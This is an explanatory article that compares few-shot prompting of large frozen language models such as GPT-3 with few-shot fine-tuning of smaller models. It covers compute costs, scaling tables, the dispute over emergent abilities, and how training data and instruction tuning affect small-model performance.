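# Few-Shot Prompting of Large Frozen Language Models and Few-Shot Fine-Tuning of Smaller Ones

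## What are the two ways to adapt a language model from a few examples?

Few-shot learning means adapting a pretrained language model to a new task with a small number of solved examples, from one to a few hundred. There are two ways to do it. In few-shot prompting, the user puts the examples in the model's input, before the case to be answered, and leaves the model unchanged. In few-shot fine-tuning, the user trains the model further on the examples, which changes its weights.

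The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "so long and thanks for", it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, high for "all" and low for "of". More precisely, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network computes these probabilities using its parameters, which are numbers set during training. Most parameters are weights, which the network multiplies by its inputs, and people often use the two words interchangeably. A model's size is measured by its number of parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion.

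Pretraining is the stage in which the model acquires its general command of language, by predicting token after token in an enormous body of text. The training program scores each prediction with a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.2 gives a loss of about 1.61, and a probability of 0.8 gives about 0.22. The program then works out, for each weight *w*, how the loss *L* would change if that weight changed slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

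*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

The learning rate η sets the size of each step, or gradient update. Fine-tuning continues this procedure on data for a particular task. A frozen model is a pretrained model whose weights stay the same when it is used for a new task.

Models like GPT-3 are autoregressive, meaning they generate text from left to right, with each token becoming part of the input for the next. Masked models learn in pretraining to predict hidden tokens in a sentence (15 per cent of the tokens for BERT, Google's 2018 model) from the words on both sides. Jurafsky and Martin note that masked models are not used to generate running text and tend to be much smaller; the original BERT has about 100 million parameters. In 2020, prompting was mostly done with large autoregressive models and few-shot fine-tuning with small masked ones, so it is easy to confuse the effect of the method with the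 effect of the model.

### One review, four inputs

*Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (Gao, Fisch and Chen, 2020) gives the example of classifying the review "No reason to watch it." as positive or negative.

Zero-shot prompting describes the task and offers no solved examples. The input might be:

```
Decide whether the film review is positive or negative.
Review: No reason to watch it. Sentiment:
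```

The prompt ends where the answer belongs. A program then compares the probabilities that the model assigns to "positive" and "negative" as the next word and picks the more probable word, without changing any of the model's weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, evaluated GPT-3 on classification in much the same way, giving the classes meaningful names such as "True" and "False" instead of 1 and 0.

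A model fresh from pretraining may fail to follow an instruction because it continues the text instead of answering it. An early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." Developers now correct this with instruction tuning, fine-tuning the model on many tasks phrased as instructions so that it handles new ones better. The 2020 version of GPT-3 had no such training.

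Few-shot prompting adds demonstrations, solved examples in the same format as the question. With two made-up ones the input becomes:

```
Decide whether each film review is positive or negative.
Review: A warm and very funny film. Sentiment: positive
Review: The plot never gets going. Sentiment: negative
Review: No reason to watch it. Sentiment:
```

With one demonstration this would be one-shot prompting, and with K demonstrations, K-shot prompting. Researchers also call it in-context learning, and some papers from 2020 call it "priming". The weights again stay the same. The demonstrations change only the activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes for each input. These don't persist after the request, so a user has to send the demonstrations again to get the same behaviour in a later one.

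Standard fine-tuning needs neither an instruction nor an answer word. The input is the bare review, which the software places between a marker that opens the sequence and a marker that closes it:

```
No reason to watch it.
```

The answer comes from a new part of the network. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, showed that a pretrained masked model needs only one additional output layer, a classification head, to do well on a wide range of tasks. The pretrained network turns the opening marker into a list of numbers **h** that stands for the whole input, and the new layer multiplies this list by a table of weights **W** to get one score per class:

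p(class | review) = softmax(**W** **h**)

The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In RoBERTa-large, a masked model of about 355 million parameters, **h** has 1,024 entries, so a two-class task adds 2,048 new weights. These start at random values, so before training the output has nothing to do with whether the reviewer liked the film, regardless of what the pretrained network has learned about words like "no reason". Training on labelled reviews must find useful values for the new weights, and it usually adjusts the pretrained weights as well. With only thirty-two reviews, the model may overfit, meaning that it fits the training examples in ways that do not carry over to new ones.

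Template-based fine-tuning keeps the weight updates and drops the new layer. A template is a fixed wording that turns the input into a text with a gap:

```
No reason to watch it. It was ___.
```

Each class is represented in the gap by a label word, here "great" for positive and "terrible" for negative. Some papers call this mapping a verbalizer. The model predicts the class whose label word it assigns a higher probability, and each training step on a labelled negative review raises the probability of "terrible". Pretraining has already given the model an output layer for filling gaps, so it somewhat usefully favours the right word before fine-tuning starts. An autoregressive model can also use a template if the gap comes at the end.

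The two ways differ in whether the weights change, not in whether the input contains a prompt. Gao and colleagues combined them by adding demonstrations to the input of a model they were fine-tuning.

### How few is "few"

Fine-tuning traditionally relied on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100, because that was how many would typically fit in its context window, the maximum number of tokens it could process at once. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, so 32 demonstrations had to average fewer than 64 tokens each, which is enough for one-line reviews but far too few for questions about a long passage. The small masked models had windows of only 512 tokens. Current models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, so the window no longer limits demonstrations in this way, but Jurafsky and Martin still advise using few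 because each additional one helps less.

Papers on fine-tuning count examples differently from papers on prompting, which matters when comparing results. Brown and colleagues give K as the total number of examples. Gao and colleagues use 16 per class, which makes 32 examples for a task with two classes, 48 for three and 96 for six. They also use a validation set of the same size to choose settings such as the learning rate. A "16-shot" result on film reviews, which have two classes, therefore uses 64 labelled reviews, 32 for training and 32 for validation.

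More labelled examples give fine-tuning more data to train on, while adding them to a prompt helps less and less. The break-even point is the number of examples at which a fine-tuned small model overtakes a prompted large one, and it varies with the task and the two models.

### What each way costs

Prompting requires no training, but the demonstrations add computation to every prediction. If each demonstration is about as long as the question, a prompt with k demonstrations takes roughly k + 1 times as much computation as the question alone, as Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) explain in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*. With 32 demonstrations, classifying "No reason to watch it." takes about 33 times as much computation as it would zero-shot, and the same applies to every later review. Fine-tuning requires computation for training once,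 after which the model processes only the review and perhaps a few words of template.

Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations, for a typical case of 41 demonstrations of 98 tokens each and a question of 103 tokens. One prediction by GPT-3 takes 2 × 175 billion × (41 × 98 + 103), or about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations. One prediction by their own fine-tuned 11-billion-parameter model takes about 1.1 × 10¹². Training that model took 2.7 × 10¹⁶ operations, about as many as 20 predictions by GPT-3. The training ran for half an hour on one graphics processor and cost about two dollars.

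The gap in computation at prediction time is nearly 1,300-fold, and the demonstrations account for a factor of 40. The remaining factor of about 32 arises because GPT-3 is 16 times larger and because the smaller model passes each token through only half of its network. Someone choosing between prompting and fine-tuning the same model should therefore expect only the factor of 40.

Part of that factor is avoidable. In an autoregressive model the computation for earlier tokens does not depend on later ones, so a program can store the results for the demonstrations and reuse them for each new question. Liu and colleagues estimated that such caching would reduce the computation in their typical case about 41-fold. GPT-3 would still need around 30 times the computation of their fine-tuned model, though by the same estimate the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 would come within about 20%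 of the fine-tuned model. Caching also takes a lot of memory. For 32 demonstrations of 512 tokens each, GPT-3's stored values would fill more than 144 gigabytes.

Caching has since become a standard commercial service, but prompts must meet a minimum length. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) gives the minimum as 1,024 tokens at OpenAI and Anthropic and 4,096 at Google, and finds that savings grow with prompt length. Thirty-two one-line reviews can fall short of either minimum. The demonstrations also have to be the same every time. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that a user who picks the most similar examples for each question cannot cache them. The same applies to most of Brown and colleagues' SuperGLUE tasks, where they drew a new random set for each question. Even with caching, long prompts are slower than short ones. In a test with GPT-4.1 in *Distilling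 Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025), prompts with 150 demonstrations remained much slower than prompts with eight, plausibly because the model has to refer to the whole stored context for each token it generates.

Prompting takes much less storage than ordinary fine-tuning. The tokens of 41 demonstrations take up about 16 kilobytes, whereas fine-tuning produces a complete new copy of the model for every task. For the model that Liu and colleagues started from, each copy is 41.5 gigabytes. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning avoids most of this storage by training a small set of added or selected parameters and leaving the rest fixed. LoRA, the most common form, trains pairs of narrow matrices and adds their products to the model's existing weight matrices. Liu and colleagues used a different variant that needed 4.2 megabytes per task.

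Prompting is also more convenient, because one frozen model can serve any number of tasks at once and a user can switch tasks by typing a new prompt. Fine-tuning requires access to the model's weights or a provider willing to do the training, and many of the strongest models are available to outsiders only through a website or an API.

### The puzzle of 2020

The two ways have been compared on SuperGLUE (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of eight English language-understanding tasks that were beyond the systems of the time but within reach of most college-educated speakers. The tasks include answering a yes/no question about a passage and telling whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, such as "board" in "Room and board" and "He nailed boards across the windows". A model's overall score is the unweighted average of its scores on the eight tasks.

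Brown and colleagues prompted GPT-3 with 32 demonstrations per task and reached an average score of 71.8, slightly above a BERT model fine-tuned on the full training sets. Smaller versions of GPT-3 did clearly worse, which suggested that only very large models could learn from a few examples. Within months, *It's Not Just Size That Matters* (Schick and Schütze, 2020) reported an average of 74.0 from ALBERT, a masked language model with 223 million parameters, less than 1/700 the size of GPT-3. Schick and Schütze fine-tuned ALBERT through templates on 32 labelled examples per task, along with a larger set of unlabelled examples.

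Either model size matters less than the GPT-3 results suggested, or it matters for prompting but much less for fine-tuning, or the two scores do not measure the same thing. The following sections test these possibilities, first against the evidence available at the time and then against results from models trained since.

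## How does few-shot prompting improve with model size?

GPT-3's average of 71.8 on SuperGLUE came from the largest of eight models that Brown and colleagues built to measure the effect of size. The models range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, a 1,400-fold difference. All eight have the same basic design and context window, and each processed 300 billion tokens of the same mix of web pages, books and Wikipedia, so the computation used in training rises with the number of parameters.

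From 125 million to 13 billion parameters, each model is roughly two to three times as large as the one below it, but the largest model, at 175 billion, is about 13 times as large as the next largest. A sharp rise in performance between those two models could have happened at any size in between.

Brown and colleagues tested the models zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot on more than two dozen datasets. The few-shot prompts held 32 demonstrations in total for SuperGLUE, 50 for arithmetic and 100 for word puzzles. Most SuperGLUE comparisons between model sizes use the publicly labelled development set, because the test set's answers are private and Brown and colleagues submitted only the largest model's few-shot results for scoring. That model averages 73.2 on the development set.

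| Parameters | Zero-shot | One-shot | 32-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 40.6 | 54.4 | 50.2 |
| 350 million | 47.4 | 55.1 | 56.2 |
| 760 million | 46.8 | 56.7 | 56.8 |
| 1.3 billion | 49.6 | 57.8 | 60.0 |
| 2.7 billion | 50.1 | 61.2 | 64.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 52.3 | 59.7 | 63.6 |
| 13 billion | 54.4 | 64.3 | 66.9 |
| 175 billion | 58.2 | 68.9 | 73.2 |

(Schick and Schütze, who reprint the last column, give 50.1 for the smallest model, a difference of rounding.)

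The 32-shot average rises by 23 points over the whole range of sizes, or about 2.2 points per doubling. Going from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters adds 6.3 points over nearly four doublings, slightly less than the average rate. The averages show no size at which few-shot prompting suddenly starts to work. They are also somewhat noisy, since the 6.7-billion-parameter model does worse than the 2.7-billion-parameter one in both the one-shot and 32-shot settings.

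The zero-shot averages are about six points too low because every model scored 0.0% zero-shot on WiC, the SuperGLUE task of telling whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Always giving the same answer would get about half the questions right, so the zeros probably come from a fault in the prompt or the scoring. They make demonstrations look more useful than they are, but they don't affect the trend because they lower the average equally at every model size. The gap between zero-shot and 32-shot prompting grows from 9.6 points in the smallest model to 15.0 in the largest.

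### Smooth growth, no growth and sudden growth

Few-shot accuracy changes much less evenly with model size on individual tasks than on average. The following table gives few-shot accuracy in per cent on six tasks, with the number of demonstrations in brackets.

| Parameters | TriviaQA (64) | Cycled letters (100) | Inserted symbols (100) | RTE (32) | ANLI, round 1 (50) | Two-digit addition (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
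| 125 million | 7.0 | 4.6 | 0.1 | 52.3 | 32.1 | 2.0 |
| 350 million | 16.3 | 9.3 | 0.3 | 48.4 | 32.5 | 4.1 |
| 760 million | 26.5 | 10.7 | 2.2 | 46.9 | 30.9 | 3.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 32.1 | 14.5 | 4.2 | 50.9 | 32.5 | 4.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 42.3 | 16.7 | 6.6 | 56.3 | 33.5 | 8.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 51.6 | 21.9 | 11.0 | 49.5 | 33.1 | 11.9 |
| 13 billion | 57.5 | 27.7 | 27.3 | 60.6 | 33.3 | 55.5 |
| 175 billion | 71.2 | 37.9 | 67.2 | 72.9 | 36.8 | 100.0 |

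Accuracy on TriviaQA, which asks factual questions without supplying any text to consult, rises with each increase in model size. Accuracy also grows smoothly on most of the word puzzles that Brown and colleagues invented, including two anagram puzzles and the cycled-letters puzzle, in which the model has to turn "lyinevitab" back into "inevitably". On the puzzle with inserted symbols, in which "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" stands for "succession", accuracy rises faster at the largest sizes. Every model scored under 1% on words spelled backwards.

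On tasks that compare two sentences, most of the models did no better than guessing. RTE asks whether the second sentence follows from the first, so guessing gets about 50%. ANLI adds the possibility that the sentences contradict each other, which lowers chance to 33%, and its makers collected examples that existing models got wrong. Every model below 175 billion parameters scored about 33% in all three rounds of ANLI. The 175-billion-parameter model reached only 36.8% in round 1 and 34.0% in round 2, but about 40% in round 3, almost halfway from chance to the best fine-tuned model of the time. Brown and colleagues put the standard deviation on round 3 at 1.2 points, so that result is well above chance.

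Brown and colleagues judged that only the largest model was convincingly better than random on RTE, but the 13-billion-parameter model scored 60.6% with 32 demonstrations and 62.8% with none. Even the largest model did poorly on WiC, scoring 55.3% on the development set and 49.4% on the test set, and none of the several phrasings they tried worked well.

Accuracy rose most abruptly with model size on arithmetic. The models answered questions such as "What is 48 plus 76?", and only exact answers counted. With 50 demonstrations, the largest model solved all 2,000 two-digit additions, 98.9% of the two-digit subtractions and about 80% of the three-digit additions. It also solved roughly a quarter of the four-digit problems and a tenth of the five-digit ones. The 13-billion-parameter model solved about half of the two-digit problems and less than 10% of everything else.

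Memorisation explains little of the improvement in arithmetic. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found 17. The largest model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation. Accuracy on two-digit addition also starts to jump before the last increase in model size, going from 11.9% to 55.5% as the parameter count roughly doubles from 6.7 billion to 13 billion.

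### What demonstrations add at each size

An in-context learning curve plots a frozen model's accuracy against the number of demonstrations in its prompt. Brown and colleagues drew such curves for the inserted-symbols puzzle and found them steeper for larger models. The 13-billion-parameter model gets 6.6% with one demonstration and 27.3% with 100. The 175-billion-parameter model gets 8.3% with an instruction alone, 45.4% with one demonstration and 67.2% with 100. Brown and colleagues concluded that the larger model seems to learn the task from the prompt, because it can hardly do the puzzle zero-shot and such puzzles are unlikely to occur in ordinary text.

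Averaged across 42 benchmarks, few-shot accuracy rises faster with model size than zero-shot accuracy, though Brown and colleagues caution against treating the average as a rigorous measure. LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, is a clear example. Fifteen demonstrations lower the smallest model's accuracy from 42.7% to 22.0% but raise the largest model's from 76.2% to 86.4%, and every model with at least 2.7 billion parameters gains accuracy. The demonstrations present each passage as a sentence with a blank at the end, which makes clear that the answer is exactly one word. The zero-shot prompt lacks this format, so the two prompts differ in wording as well as in the number of examples.

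The gain from demonstrations doesn't always grow with model size. On TriviaQA, 64 demonstrations raise the 13-billion-parameter model's score by 15.7 points and the largest model's by only 6.9, because the largest model already does well zero-shot. On the original Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to, the largest model scores 88.3% with no demonstrations and 88.6% with several. Demonstrations seem to matter most when the form of the task is unfamiliar. Once a model interprets the question correctly, more examples of the format can't supply a fact it lacks.

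Schick and Schütze compared the published scores for 32 demonstrations with those for one, because the WiC scores of zero made the zero-shot results an unfair baseline. They found that the other 31 demonstrations brought only slight improvements for most tasks and model sizes. On the SuperGLUE average, the extra demonstrations raised the largest model's score by 4.3 points and the 760-million-parameter model's by 0.1, but lowered the smallest model's by 4.2.

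The losses on single tasks can be much larger. On BoolQ, which poses yes/no questions about a passage, the smallest model falls from 52.6% with one demonstration to 43.1% with 32. On SuperGLUE's own pronoun task, the 1.3-billion-parameter model falls from 62.5% to 49.0%. On ReCoRD, which involves filling a gap in a statement about a news passage, even the largest model drops slightly, from 90.2% to 89.0%. Larger models can lose accuracy on other benchmarks too. The 13-billion-parameter model solves 73.0% of two-digit additions after one demonstration and 55.5% after 50.

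Excluding the faulty WiC scores, the first demonstration raises the largest model's SuperGLUE score by four to five points, about as much as the next 31 combined. This may also explain why, as Brown and colleagues told Schick and Schütze privately, the exact choice of demonstrations has little impact on GPT-3's performance. Schick and Schütze suspect that the choice matters little because the demonstrations themselves contribute little.

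That conclusion fits SuperGLUE better than it fits the other results. Going from one demonstration to the full set raises the largest model's score by 22 points on the inserted-symbols puzzle, 14 on LAMBADA and 16 on WebQuestions, another set of factual questions. On SuperGLUE, though, most of the gap between large and small frozen models is already present with one demonstration. The largest model leads the smallest by 14.5 points one-shot and 23.0 points 32-shot, and part of that increase occurs because extra demonstrations hurt the smallest model.

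### Is there a threshold?

The arithmetic results led some researchers to argue that certain abilities appear only above a critical size. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. With few-shot prompting, accuracy on a task that requires such an ability stays near random up to some scale and then rises well above random, so extrapolating from the small models would wrongly predict continued failure.

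Their examples include three-digit addition, which they say first appears in the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, and four- and five-digit addition, which first appears in the 175-billion-parameter version. On a suite of arithmetic problems, performance jumped at 13 billion parameters in GPT-3 and at 68 billion in LaMDA, a family of models from Google. The critical size, if there is one, therefore depends on the model family as well as the task.

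Their historical example was WiC. Brown and colleagues had suggested that GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, failed on WiC because it reads text only from left to right, and had proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google later enlarged PaLM, another left-to-right model, from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters, and the largest version, about three times the size of GPT-3, scored well above chance.

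Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring creates many of these jumps. Their argument starts from the well-established finding that a model's average loss per token falls smoothly as the model grows. Suppose it follows a power law in the number of parameters *N*, with a constant *c* and a negative exponent α. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, that probability is

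*p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)ᵅ)

and it too rises smoothly with size. Now suppose that the answer is *L* tokens long and that the scorer gives credit only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, then

accuracy ≈ *p*ᴸ

For an answer of five tokens, steady progress on each token looks like this:

| Probability that each token is right | Exact-match accuracy | Average number of wrong tokens |
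|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 8% | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens falls by the same amount at each step, but exact-match accuracy rises by five points at the first step and by 26 at the last. A chart with only a few model sizes would seem to show an ability appearing suddenly. Small test sets add to this impression, because a model that is right once in a thousand tries will usually score zero on a hundred questions.

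Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on GPT models available through OpenAI's API, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They rescored the same answers, replacing exact match with the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to correct each answer. With this scoring, the sharp jumps became smooth improvements. When they generated more test problems, even the small models answered more of them exactly right than expected by chance.

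They then turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had identified in it appeared under one of two measures, exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise. This share would be weaker evidence that the measures caused the jumps if most of the tasks used those two measures anyway. For a more direct test, Schaeffer and colleagues took LaMDA's published outputs on multiple-choice tasks where it had seemed to improve suddenly, and replaced the all-or-nothing grade with the Brier score. For a question with two options, this score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability given to the right one. The sudden improvements disappeared. They could also produce jumps in small image-recognition networks by giving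 credit only when a network classified several images correctly in a row.

A jump in exact-match accuracy is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change inside the model. Schaeffer and colleagues state that they are not claiming large language models cannot have emergent abilities.

Their formula also fits the steepest of GPT-3's curves poorly. It makes the logarithm of accuracy equal to the loss per token times −*L*, so the ratio between two models' losses can be calculated from their accuracies without knowing how long the answers are. In two-digit addition, accuracy rises from 2.0% at 125 million parameters to 11.9% at 6.7 billion, which implies that a 54-fold increase in size cut the loss by a factor of about 1.8. The next doubling, to 13 billion, raised accuracy to 55.5%, which implies that the loss fell by a factor of 3.6, and no single power law fits both drops.

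Some of the remaining jump may come from the scoring. The models output the answer to which they assign the highest probability, so a small shift in probability can turn many wrong answers into right ones at once. But the smooth curves that Schaeffer and colleagues obtained can't show whether this happened in two-digit addition, because the API offered GPT-3 only in sizes of 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. These don't include the size at which accuracy on this task rose sharply.

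Tasks with short answers pose a second difficulty. Wei and colleagues noted that exact match can hide gradual progress on long answers, but they pointed out that jumps also occur in classification. One such task is ANLI, where the model only has to choose among three labels. A finer measure will usually show small models improving on these tasks too, but not necessarily in the ability the task is meant to test.

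Suppose that one model picks one of two answers at random and gives it a probability of 0.9, while a second model always gives each answer 0.5. Both are right half the time. The first model's average Brier score is (0.1² + 0.9²)/2 = 0.41, and the second's is 0.25, where lower is better. The second model scores better because it is less overconfident, though it is no better at finding the right answer. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, a 2025 review of the dispute, similarly argues that what a measure shows about mastery of the task matters, as well as whether the measure is continuous.

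Users also can't tell from a smooth measure when a model will become useful. For example, someone who needs a sum needs every digit to be right. Wei and colleagues found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, loss improved steadily with size among small models while their accuracy stayed near chance, but they could not use this to predict the size at which accuracy would rise sharply.

Later work has not ended the disagreement. According to the same review, Du and colleagues found that abilities appear when a model's pretraining loss falls below a threshold, and that this threshold remains even under continuous measures. They therefore propose defining emergence by loss instead of size. The review also cites Lu and colleagues, who attribute the supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of in-context learning, memory and linguistic knowledge. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) accepts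 that finer scoring smooths some of the jumps but notes that other studies doubt how general this is. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) leaves open whether an ability that grows smoothly under a finer measure should still count as emergent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

The most direct recent evidence that some changes really are abrupt comes from following models during training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied five sizes of Pythia, a family of public models with 154 saved snapshots of each training run. The sizes ranged from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and each had ten runs with different random starting weights. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. For example, after the digits 1 to 9 and then 1 to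 8, the next token should be 9.

The probability that a model gave to the correct token stayed very low for much of the training and then jumped between one snapshot and the next. Probability is continuous, so all-or-nothing scoring can't have produced this jump. Runs of the same size jumped at different times, largely by chance, and some runs of the smaller models never did. Larger models jumped earlier on average, and at 160 million and 410 million parameters all ten runs succeeded. Baherwani and colleagues found similar behaviour on three other tasks and traced the jumps to sudden changes in which earlier tokens the model draws on.

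These models are small, and most of the tests consist of a single prompt, so the result does not show that a benchmark score must jump at some model size. When Baherwani and colleagues used several prompts for one task, the jumps came at slightly different times. An average over many prompts, tasks and runs could easily rise smoothly even if each part changes abruptly. This would fit both the steady rise in SuperGLUE averages and the sharp rise in GPT-3's arithmetic.

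Baherwani and colleagues cite a finding by Zhao and colleagues (2026) that on many tasks, models of the same size either succeed reliably or fail entirely depending on their random starting weights, and that success is more common at larger sizes. Brown and colleagues reported only one GPT-3 model of each size, and a second 13-billion-parameter model with different starting weights might have learned two-digit addition fully or hardly at all. The size at which an ability first appears in the series is therefore only a rough guide to the size it requires.

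## Is it the number of parameters that matters, or how the model was trained?

Textbooks still tie few-shot prompting to size. *Agentic Large Language Models* places the emergence of in-context learning "beyond hundreds of billions" of parameters and attributes it to the rich and varied knowledge that such large models contain. Since 2020, only a weaker version of this claim has held up well, which is that a small model does the task and uses examples less well than a larger model of the same generation. The stronger versions, that a small model cannot do the task whatever its prompt contains, or that it can do the task but cannot make use of examples, have not held up well.

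The eight GPT-3 models differed only in size, so their results can't show whether a developer could have got the same improvement without adding parameters.

### Fewer parameters and more tokens

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. They modelled the loss *L* as

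*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that remains even for an ideal model, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it processes more text. *A*, *B*, α and β are constants fitted to the results. The GPT-3 series varied only *N*, so it could lower only the second term.

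Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* operations, so with a fixed computing budget, training on more tokens means using fewer parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow with the square root of the budget, so with ten times the computation, a developer should use about 3.2 times as many of each. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier recommended 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens. By the newer rule, a model with 175 billion parameters should be trained on about 3.7 trillion tokens, 12 times as many as GPT-3 was. Alternatively, OpenAI could have used GPT-3's budget of about 3 × 10²³ operations to train a better model with only about 50 billion parameters.

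Hoffmann and colleagues tested the rule at full scale by building Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters, was trained on 300 billion tokens using the same amount of computation. With five demonstrations, Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects where guessing gets 25%. Gopher scored 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. Chinchilla also had a different training algorithm and a slightly different mix of text, so the extra tokens may not account for the whole gap.

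Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, went further, because they wanted to reduce the computation needed to run a model rather than to train it. They trained LLaMA-13B on a trillion tokens, or about 77 per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla and fewer than two for GPT-3. It scored 46.9% on five-shot MMLU, three points above GPT-3, with about a thirteenth of the parameters. By the 6*ND* estimate, it also took a quarter of GPT-3's training computation, so computation doesn't explain the result any better than parameters do. Touvron and colleagues used newer network components and a different mix of text as well as more tokens, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

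Across model families, size is a poor guide to few-shot accuracy. Touvron and colleagues list five-shot MMLU scores of 25.4% for PaLM-8B, 26.1% for OPT-30B, 33.6% for GPT-NeoX-20B and 35.1% for LLaMA-7B, the smallest of the four. Someone who had tested only PaLM and OPT might have concluded that 30 billion parameters were too few for the task.

Developers have since kept increasing the number of training tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes training the smaller models far past the compute-optimal point in exchange for lower running costs. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes Mellum 2, a programming model trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, over 30 times as many as GPT-3. It has 12 billion parameters but activates only 2.5 billion of them for each token, a design known as a mixture of experts. Counting only the active parameters, its training took about half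 as much computation as GPT-3's.

### Better text, larger teachers and instruction tuning

The choice of training text matters as well as the amount. Gopher and GPT-3 were trained on the same number of tokens, yet Gopher leads by 16 points on MMLU while the two are comparable on other benchmarks. Touvron and colleagues suggest that books explain this. Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM were trained on up to two terabytes of books, whereas LLaMA's books and academic papers totaled 177 gigabytes. The difference in books would also explain why LLaMA-65B trails Chinchilla on MMLU but beats it on almost every common-sense test.

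Developers can also train a small model to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, a method called distillation. *A Survey of Small Language Models* (Nguyen, Shen et al., 2024) describes BabyLLaMA, a model of 58 million parameters that learned from several teachers, and reports that distilled models can outperform their teachers when training text is scarce. Developers also have large models write synthetic training examples, for instance to fill gaps in instruction-tuning data. These methods reduce the number of parameters needed to run a capable model, but not necessarily the number needed to create one, because someone has to train the larger model first.

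Instruction tuning improves a finished model without adding any parameters. Touvron and colleagues collected five-shot MMLU scores, in per cent, for models with and without it:

| Model | Parameters | Without instruction tuning | With instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 30 billion | 26.1 | 43.2 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 55.1 | 59.6 |
| LLaMA | 65 billion | 63.4 | 68.9 |

OPT went from near chance to about GPT-3's level with the same number of parameters, so its size did not limit its first score. Flan-T5-XXL, an instruction-tuned model with 11 billion parameters, scored 55.1%, which matched the untuned PaLM with 62 billion parameters and was 11 points above GPT-3.

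Instruction tuning also makes models less dependent on demonstrations. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) recounts that FLAN, an early instruction-tuned model with 137 billion parameters, beat GPT-3 in over 80% of evaluations when both were prompted zero-shot. FLAN was also a large model, so this result is evidence about the training method rather than about size.

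### What small models score now

The *Mellum2 Technical Report* compares five recent base models, that is, models pretrained but not instruction-tuned. The following table shows their scores, in per cent, alongside those Touvron and colleagues report for GPT-3 and LLaMA-13B. GPT-3's GSM8K score comes from *Agentic Large Language Models*.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 (175B) | LLaMA (13B) | Qwen2.5 (7B) | OLMo 3 (7B) | Qwen3 (4B) | Qwen3.5 (4B) | Mellum 2 (2.5B active) |
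|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.9 | 46.9 | 71.8 | 62.1 | 71.1 | 74.2 | 70.9 |
| GSM8K | about 15 | 17.8 | 81.9 | 73.5 | 82.0 | 80.1 | 81.7 |
| HellaSwag | 78.9 | 79.2 | 78.9 | 74.2 | 73.7 | 75.3 | 73.7 |
| WinoGrande | 70.2 | 73.0 | 73.3 | 69.5 | 71.2 | 70.8 | 65.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.4 | 52.7 | 51.3 | 53.6 | 51.2 | 54.9 | 53.5 |

The comparison with the older models is approximate because GPT-3 and LLaMA were tested with five demonstrations on MMLU and none on the last three benchmarks, while the Mellum 2 table doesn't give the number of demonstrations. Prompts have also improved. In early tests, demonstrations that wrote out the intermediate steps raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 16% to 47%.

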